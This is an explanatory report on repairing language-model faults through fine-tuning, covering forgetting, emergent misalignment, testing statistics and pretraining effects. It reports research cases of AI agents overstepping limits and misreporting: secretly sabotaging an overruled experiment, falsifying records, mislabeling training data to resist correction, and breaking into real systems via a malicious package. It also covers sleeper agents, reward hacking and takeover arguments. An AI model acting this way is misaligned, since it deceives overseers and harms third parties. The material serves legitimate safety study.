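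A developer probably gains more by improving the answers and removing older examples that reward the fault than by adding more examples of the same kind. For seven of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, the better repairs did not use noticeably more data. The repairs also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra data would be useless.

The developer should compare candidate repairs on several different kinds of tests, including some that record how the model uses tools. At least one test should play no part in choosing the repair, because repeatedly picking the version with the best score gradually fits the repair to the test. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmarks to select methods for further study, then used the Petri audit as a fresh check. The developer needs to run the tests again after any later round of training.

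Even a varied set of tests covers only the situations someone thought to include. After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code.

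## What can a repair damage?

An assistant's behaviours share weights, so repairing one can affect the others. The weights that help it keep the answer 29 also help it translate French, write code and refuse dangerous requests. Some side effects are welcome, as when training on ethical advice improved a model's conduct as an agent. Others are regressions, which users may notice before the developer does.

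### Why one behaviour moves another

The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, $\eta$, from the weights. If $g_A$ is the gradient of the repair's loss and $g_B$ is the gradient of the loss on some other task, one step of the repair changes the other task's loss by about

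$$\Delta L_B\approx-\eta\,(g_A\cdot g_B)$$

The product $g_A\cdot g_B$ is the sum, over all weights, of the two gradients' values multiplied together. If it is positive, the repair also helps the other task, but if it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and the repair makes the other task worse.

Suppose a model has only two weights and $\eta$ is 0.1. The gradient of the repair loss is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient of the translation loss is $(1, -3)$. Their dot product is $2\times1+1\times(-3)=-1$, so one step raises the translation loss by about 0.1 while lowering the repair loss by about 0.5. The conflict comes from the second weight, which the repair lowers even though raising it would improve translation.

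The formula holds only for small steps. If the model already does a task about as well as it can, the gradient for that task is close to zero and the first steps of a repair barely harm it. The harm then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so a repair can look safe early in training and do damage later.

### Lost abilities

OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage, choosing a plausible continuation of a text, and translating from French. People still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so OpenAI would not have found the losses from their ratings alone.

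OpenAI's remedy was an early form of replay. During RL, staff mixed in updates that made the original pretraining text more likely. This greatly reduced the losses, and raters liked the answers as much as before.

The two-weight example shows why replay works and why it slows the repair. If the developer averages the repair's gradient with the translation gradient, the combined gradient is $(1.5, -1)$. One step now lowers the translation loss by 0.45, but it lowers the repair's loss by only 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the same repair takes more steps. Replay also protects only the abilities that its examples exercise, and some models need a lot of it, as A3's Llama model did.

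A repair can damage some abilities and not others. Chen and colleagues selected ten repairs. Scores on a test of general knowledge stayed level or rose after eight of them, but instruction-following got worse after all ten, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have seen little wrong.

### Refusing too much or too little

Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" They also need to test it on harmful requests, because a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on the harmless ones. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* therefore reports over-refusals alongside its jailbreak results.

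The damage can be severe when the training data are one-sided, as Morrison and colleagues' safety examples were. Over-refusal also disqualified the highest-scoring repair in one of Chen and colleagues' 2026 searches.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too little. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies in which a small amount of training data, sometimes entirely harmless, weakened a model's refusals. This happened even with LoRA. A developer who repairs the February fault should therefore test whether the model refuses too much or too little, even though the training conversations contain nothing dangerous.

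### When a method helps with one fault and worsens another

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested a repair that trains a model to behave the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. They planted a fault in each of several open models and measured it before and after the training. The table shows the average change in the fault, in percentage points, for two versions of the method, one that matches the model's answers and one that matches its internal values.

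| Planted fault | Matching answers | Matching internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misconduct after narrow training | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The sycophancy result seems strange because earlier work used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Both methods treat the model's answer to a plain prompt as correct. An ordinary assistant usually answers a plain prompt honestly, but Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to plain prompts, so the training reinforced those answers. The 10-point rise was also less consistent than the other results and could be due to chance.

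Each model had a different planted fault, so these figures do not show that repairing reward hacking makes the same assistant more sycophantic. A separate test does show a side effect within a model. Before consistency training, the models almost never helped with harmful requests, and their harmful compliance scores averaged 0.003. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

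A released assistant may be at less risk. When models were trained on selected or revised versions of their own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the post-trained versions. Africa and Mani still recommend dealing with sycophancy before any consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour afterwards.

As a related precaution, Chen and colleagues worked on all ten faults in the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint together and rejected any dataset that made one of them significantly worse.

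### Broad misconduct from narrow data

A surprising side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with code containing a security weakness. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

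Two of their controls did not produce the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025): training on secure code, and training on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the context in which the assistant gave the code also mattered.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set of answers, asked them 44 unrelated questions, and counted responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused such misconduct, but the correct answers did not.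 For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. This matters for repairs because developers checking data are most likely to miss subtle errors. RL had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers.

The reported rates vary widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives rates between 16.67% and 35% across its models and subjects. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached 40% in a model with 14 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that such scores shift substantially when a different model grades the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misconduct from a general loss of ability.

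All of these experiments used deliberately bad data, and the data for a real repair would normally contain far fewer errors. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of fixed size to see how many errors lead to misconduct. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only when 75% of the code examples were bad. When they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive but didn't show the broad misconduct of the other models.

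No one has tested a careless sycophancy repair in this way. But if many of the February conversations showed the assistant defending wrong dates, the developer would be training it on confident false answers, which resemble the bad advice used in these experiments.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues think the training strengthens a character the model learned from its pretraining text, which contains many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

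To test this, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal values into millions of components, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. One component responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misconduct. The component was already more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the 44 questions revealed no misconduct at that level.

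*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises further evidence for a shared cause. Models trained separately on different bad data changed in nearly the same internal direction, and the training altered overlapping sets of parameters.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the malicious character and the shared direction. They argue that misconduct spreads to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. Prompts closer to the centre got worse answers after the bad training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how bad the answers were. Before that training, the correlation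 was only −0.07.

The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of prompts and from whichever layer of each model gave the best result. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that a model's internal values before fine-tuning predict which prompts it will answer badly afterwards.

Li and colleagues also changed the data's format while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The internal directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction for insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one for medical advice. When they used the insecure-code direction to try to correct a model trained on bad medical advice, the model's misconduct increased.

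The shared direction may therefore exist only among datasets of a similar form. A developer can act on both accounts before the dispute is settled by monitoring the suspicious component during training and testing most heavily on prompts whose internal representations are close to those of the repair data.

### How easily good data reverse it

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

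The reversal was less complete than it looks from these figures. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health data had mainly stopped the misconduct from spreading beyond code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to fix the model at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the same model misbehave, recover and misbehave again. This doesn't show that length explains OpenAI's result, but it suggests that a quickly repaired model can quickly relapse, as the story-writing models did when researchers trained them to use plot twists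 again.

### Penalties, smaller steps and merging

Besides replay, a developer can add a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran RL with and without the penalty on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same either way, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. So in RL the penalty usually adds little protection, though it may help more in methods that allow greater drift.

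Penalties aimed at one internal feature can also fail because training can bypass them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a case in which this happened by the second pass through the data, after researchers penalised the components linked to misconduct.

When Chen, Razin and colleagues cut the learning rate for SFT to a tenth, the models forgot less but did not learn the new task as well, even with five times as many passes through the data. Changing fewer weights does not guarantee safety, because training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment.

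In merging, the developer adds only a fraction of the repair's change to the original weights. In Morrison and colleagues' comparison, merging did much less damage than continued training, but it also made the safety training less effective. The square law from the two-weight example suggests why merging can reduce the damage by more than it weakens the repair. If another task's gradient starts near zero, applying half of the change causes about a quarter of the harm, while the model keeps roughly half of the repair or more. If the gradients oppose each other from the start, the harm falls only by about half.

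### Training on the model's own answers

The strongest evidence is for training a model on answers it produces itself, as RL does. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared RL with SFT that used answers from a larger model. They trained each model on one task, then measured its average loss of accuracy on the others, including two safety tests. The table's figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

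| Model and new task | Gain from SFT | Loss elsewhere | Gain from RL | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
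| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught both models more about following instructions, but in every row it did more damage elsewhere.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern and looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi\right)\right]$$

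Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. The average is over the original model's answers, so the quantity is large if answers that were common under $\pi_0$ are rare under $\pi$.

In a small image classifier, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58%. In language models it accounted for 71%, and Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the link did not always hold in their experiments. The quantity is still useful for a repair because the developer can measure it on the repair's own prompts, without a list of everything the model might forget.

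This also explains why the model forgets less with RL. A task often has many correct answers, and RL reinforces the ones the model already gives. SFT pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset, which may be far from its own. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the classifier on the correct answers closest to its existing ones, it forgot even less than with RL. The choice of training answers therefore matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

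A developer can use this finding in SFT, but may have to generate new answers during training. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT on a single batch of correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. SFT caused little or no forgetting when they used new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

A single batch may be enough to repair sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compared two ways of training the small model Gemma 2 2B, SFT on old answers from GPT-3.5 and training on Gemma's own new answers. Both raised the share of answers without sycophancy from about 49% to 62%. Training on the old answers cut the score on a general knowledge test from 61.0 to 52.8, while training on Gemma's own answers resulted in a score of 61.6. Reducing sycophancy probably takes a smaller change than teaching a new skill, since the model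 already gives good answers when users don't press it. For the February repair, the model's own replies to questions asked without pressure are therefore cheap to generate and relatively safe to train on.

### How damage builds up over rounds

In a series of short repairs, each repair starts from the weights the previous one produced, so their effects on another task add up. If several repairs push the model in the same direction, for example towards keeping its answer when challenged, the harm is more likely to accumulate than to cancel out.

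A developer can miss a loss of ability if each test allows a large margin of error. One of Chen and colleagues' repairs, for reward hacking, lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics by 10 points but passed, because their ability tests could fail to detect losses of up to about 11 to 13 points. Two rounds like that would lower the score by 20 points, and both could pass if the developer compared each checkpoint only with the one before it. Comparing every new checkpoint with a fixed early one would reveal the loss.

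Starting again from the pretrained model doesn't fully prevent accumulated damage, because the growing dataset can also cause it. Dinan and colleagues trained a new classifier in each round, and its score on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell slightly every time, by 5.3 points in total. Releasing several repairs together can also hide damage, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

Larger tests help, but the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. To reduce a margin of 12 points to 2, a developer would need about 7,200 questions instead of 200.

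Comparing the two checkpoints' answers to each question can detect damage with a smaller test. Suppose that on 200 questions, 24 answers turn from right to wrong after a repair and 4 turn from wrong to right. The score falls by 10 points, which is within a 12-point margin. But if the repair had no real effect on accuracy, the 28 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 5,000.

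This comparison also reveals damage that doesn't change the overall score. If 20 answers turn wrong and 20 others turn right, the score stays the same, but users who relied on the first 20 now have a worse assistant. The developer can add the lost answers to the replay data and try the repair again, but will then need new test questions.

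## Which faults does fine-tuning leave in place?

A developer can only target faults it knows about, and some never appear in its tests. Other faults come from pretraining, and a small repair changes very little of what the model learned then. Critics of repeated repair add that it may remove only the faults that are easy to see.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tests a repaired assistant on $n$ independent cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is

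$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If an assistant fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A developer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, this limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

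A small test can yield more information if it records more than a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each prompt leads to a bad answer. If $p_i$ is that probability for prompt $i$, the chance of at least one bad answer across $n$ prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, a test of 100 prompts will produce no bad answers 99% of the time, but 10,000 prompts will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

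Much of the risk often lies in a few prompts, and the worst prompt becomes riskier as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks roughly as a power of $n$, so a developer can use the trend to estimate the risk across more prompts than it tested. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts fail at least 0.03% of the time and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1.8% of the time. Between those two points, $-\log Q(n)$ halves. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in $n$, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will fail at least about 14% of the time and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least about 37%.

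The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to alert a developer to a fault that its tests have not yet triggered, but not to show that a fault is absent.

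### Why real use is harder than the tests

The $3/n$ limit and these forecasts assume that the test cases are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Suppose a developer tests the February repair on 10,000 conversations in which the user objects once, but in 1% of real conversations the user argues for much longer, and the assistant gives in during 10% of those. The assistant would then fail in a million of every billion conversations, over three times the supposed limit, and more tests with a single objection would never reveal these failures.

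Tests also tend to resemble one another. If the 10,000 conversations consist of 100 templates, each used with 100 different dates, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit closer to 3 in 100.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those found after the model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

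When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

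"Calculator hacking" is a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, for instance in how tools behave. They estimate that if the environment had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

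Even more realistic simulations can miss rare faults. Before they had GPT-5.4's results, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misconduct would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. A fault just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

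### New misconduct after the blackmail repair

By the summer of 2026, new Claude models scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then tested models from six developers for misconduct in other simulated workplaces and found four kinds.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros and reported that the run had gone well. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models, only one interfered secretly, and only once. Many of the others also interfered, but told the team.

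In another scenario, the agent runs on the laptop of a company founder who is hiding a \$35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 learned that its company had published a misleading safety result. It tried and failed to email outside auditors, then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question about it for a chat channel shared with researchers at other companies.

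The last kind of misconduct matters most for repair, because developers use models to grade training data. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to make such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the error rate on the same transcripts fell to 16.7%. If the purpose of a repair conflicts with the grader's values, the grader could therefore spoil the training data.

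The researchers reduced this fault by defining compliance more strictly in the instructions. This cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no label. The change worked better on Claude Opus 4.8, which gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. The researchers propose fixed versions of all these scenarios that developers can share for future testing.

These results don't show that the blackmail repair caused the other faults. Anthropic did not train Gemini or DeepSeek, and the researchers deliberately searched for failures and adapted scenarios to particular models, so the rates are not estimates of real use. But a near-perfect score on blackmail was evidently a poor guide to Claude's honesty as a grader. The score may also overstate the repair, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signs that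 it recognised a test.

### An audit that gave no warning

When a model misbehaves in a simulation, it is unclear whether it would do the same in reality. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

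Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a leaked password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

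Anthropic calls the two underlying faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It had seen milder forms of both, but its checks before release did not show that they could be this severe. It had never tested the model on an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the rules.

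Testing can easily miss such a fault. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs with a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts would have had roughly a 65% chance of containing none. Yet when Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. A fault can be rare overall but likely in one situation, so a developer may learn more from finding that situation than from running thousands more ordinary tests.

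The auditing program actively tried to provoke misconduct, so the 82% does not predict how often the model would misbehave in real use. In every harmful run, the model also correctly claimed that something in the scenario was fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, which is much lower but still high.

Anthropic's standard pre-release tests now include this scenario, tasks that give a model an incentive to leave its sandbox (the isolated environment it works in), and a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic is also adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

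Staff also fixed or removed many flawed RL training tasks, including some where the intended solution was missing and the model had tried things such as guessing passwords. They added more tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model earns a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone.

Early versions of such tasks existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company made one version of the model with the tasks and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

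A later experiment supports that judgment. Staff took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's RL training and trained it further on a larger set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. More training on the right behaviour would probably have reduced the fault, but Anthropic's tests at the time made it look unnecessary.

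### Faults that begin in pretraining

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Other faults may start before post-training, if stories and articles about badly behaved AIs teach a model how an AI is expected to behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model received ordinary data, and another received data with most discussion of AI filtered out. A third received ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which AIs behaved badly, and a fourth received ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which they behaved well. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total. The models then answered questions that offered an acceptable action and a tempting but harmful one. The table gives the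 share of harmful choices.

| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples to the pretraining data worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit lasted through post-training. All the models went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the good examples.

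This comparison makes post-training look weaker than it is. The safety data used in post-training dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language, while the questions were about faults such as deception and power-seeking. A repair aimed at those faults might have done better. Multiple-choice answers also show what a model predicts an AI would do, which may differ from what the model itself does as an agent.

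Each of these models took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, over 2,000 times as many as the hypothetical February repair used on a model a tenth of the size. However, most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only during the last tenth of pretraining, which developers often call midtraining. Changing this stage takes far less compute than starting again, though the developer still has to repeat post-training afterwards.

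### Two results that seem to disagree

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a disappointing result from adding documents midway through training. OpenAI trained copies of a pretrained model, about the size of its o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy received documents about well-behaved AIs, another received documents about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received SFT and RL for reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

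The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but with smaller gaps. On tests of conversation, the two kinds of documents mostly had similar effects, and the copies trained on them did at least as well as the third. All three had similar average scores on tests of behaviour as an agent. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI safety may make the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AIs in those documents do.

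Training on Anthropic's documents, by contrast, greatly reduced blackmail, and the reduction lasted through later RL. OpenAI's results partly agree with this. Its copies differed clearly in two conversation tests, including the one for blackmail, where the copy that had read about good behaviour did better. The companies also used different material. OpenAI used accounts of AIs choosing one action over another, whereas much of Anthropic's material discussed its written principles for Claude.

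Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explaining the principles matters. They trained two copies of a model on different explanations for the same preferences about cheese, one based on affordability and the other on American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the preferences alone. The copy trained on the affordability explanation went on to favour cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the other favoured more pro-American positions in politics.

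The later training may matter as much as the documents. Li and colleagues trained models on documents about a written specification for good conduct, then fine-tuned them on conversations that demonstrated it. Misconduct in blackmail-like tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. OpenAI used only the document stage, leaving out safety training to isolate the documents' effect.

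Heavy reasoning training could also have weakened the documents' influence. In one of Li and colleagues' models, the documents' advantage disappeared once the model was fine-tuned on enough examples with written reasoning. By then, both methods had almost eliminated misconduct, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. Too little text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens, while OpenAI suggests that 340 million may have been too few.

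For a developer, documents therefore look like a way to make later fine-tuning carry further. The evidence that they can replace it is weak.

### Knowledge that the model should not have

Some faults consist of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Training a model to refuse leaves this knowledge in the weights, where a jailbreak or further fine-tuning may bring it out. Unlearning tries to remove it from the finished model. A simple version minimises

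$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is the usual loss on general text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the unwanted text, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at predicting everything else.

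A model can fail to produce a fact and still store it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned. The models then recovered up to 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts. The retraining had not included those facts, so the models must have kept them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, much more than models with protections added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example in results from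 a search tool.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix an assistant already in use. It also removes the knowledge for everyone, including legitimate researchers. Anthropic has described a possible compromise, a pretraining method that confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off.

For a single wrong fact, a developer can edit the weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that a small calculated change to one matrix could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) showed in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that such edits often fail to update related facts. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*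 that after many edits in a row, models lost earlier edits and other abilities, slowly at first and then abruptly. Editing wouldn't help with the February fault in any case, since the assistant's weights already contain the right answer.

### The argument that repair selects for hidden faults

The hidden faults discussed so far were ones that repairs had missed, but two essays from 2022 argue that repeated repair can make the problem worse. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that developers can probably handle problems that they can see and try several times to fix, so the greatest danger comes when this process breaks down. This can happen, for example, because an AI becomes powerful too quickly or because its faults do not look like faults. Training on human approval can cause the second kind of breakdown because it rewards whatever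 looks good to the raters.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the mechanism in more detail in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model on many kinds of tasks. The company is racing its competitors and takes only obvious safety measures, such as penalising bad behaviour it finds. Because raters make mistakes, a model that understands its training can sometimes score higher by deceiving them than by being honest. If the company catches and penalises a deception, the model may learn either to be honest or to deceive only when nobody will notice, and both lead to good scores on the next test.

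Fine-tuning can raise the share of faults that are hidden partly because it removes more of the visible ones. Suppose a model has 50 visible faults and 50 hidden ones, and a round of repair removes 40 visible faults and 5 hidden ones. Hidden faults now make up 45 of the remaining 55. A clean test result is less informative than before, although the model has improved. The argument that repair does harm depends on a further claim, that repair turns visible faults into hidden ones. If 10 of the 40 visible faults had become harder to see instead of being removed, the model would now have 55 hidden faults, up from 50.

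There is some evidence that fine-tuning can turn visible faults into hidden ones. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test can hide misconduct more than it reduces it. In the 2024 sleeper agents study, models also sometimes became better at hiding their bad behaviour, although researchers had planted that behaviour on purpose.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson without any deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. More training on those levels would have produced perfect scores without correcting the fault.

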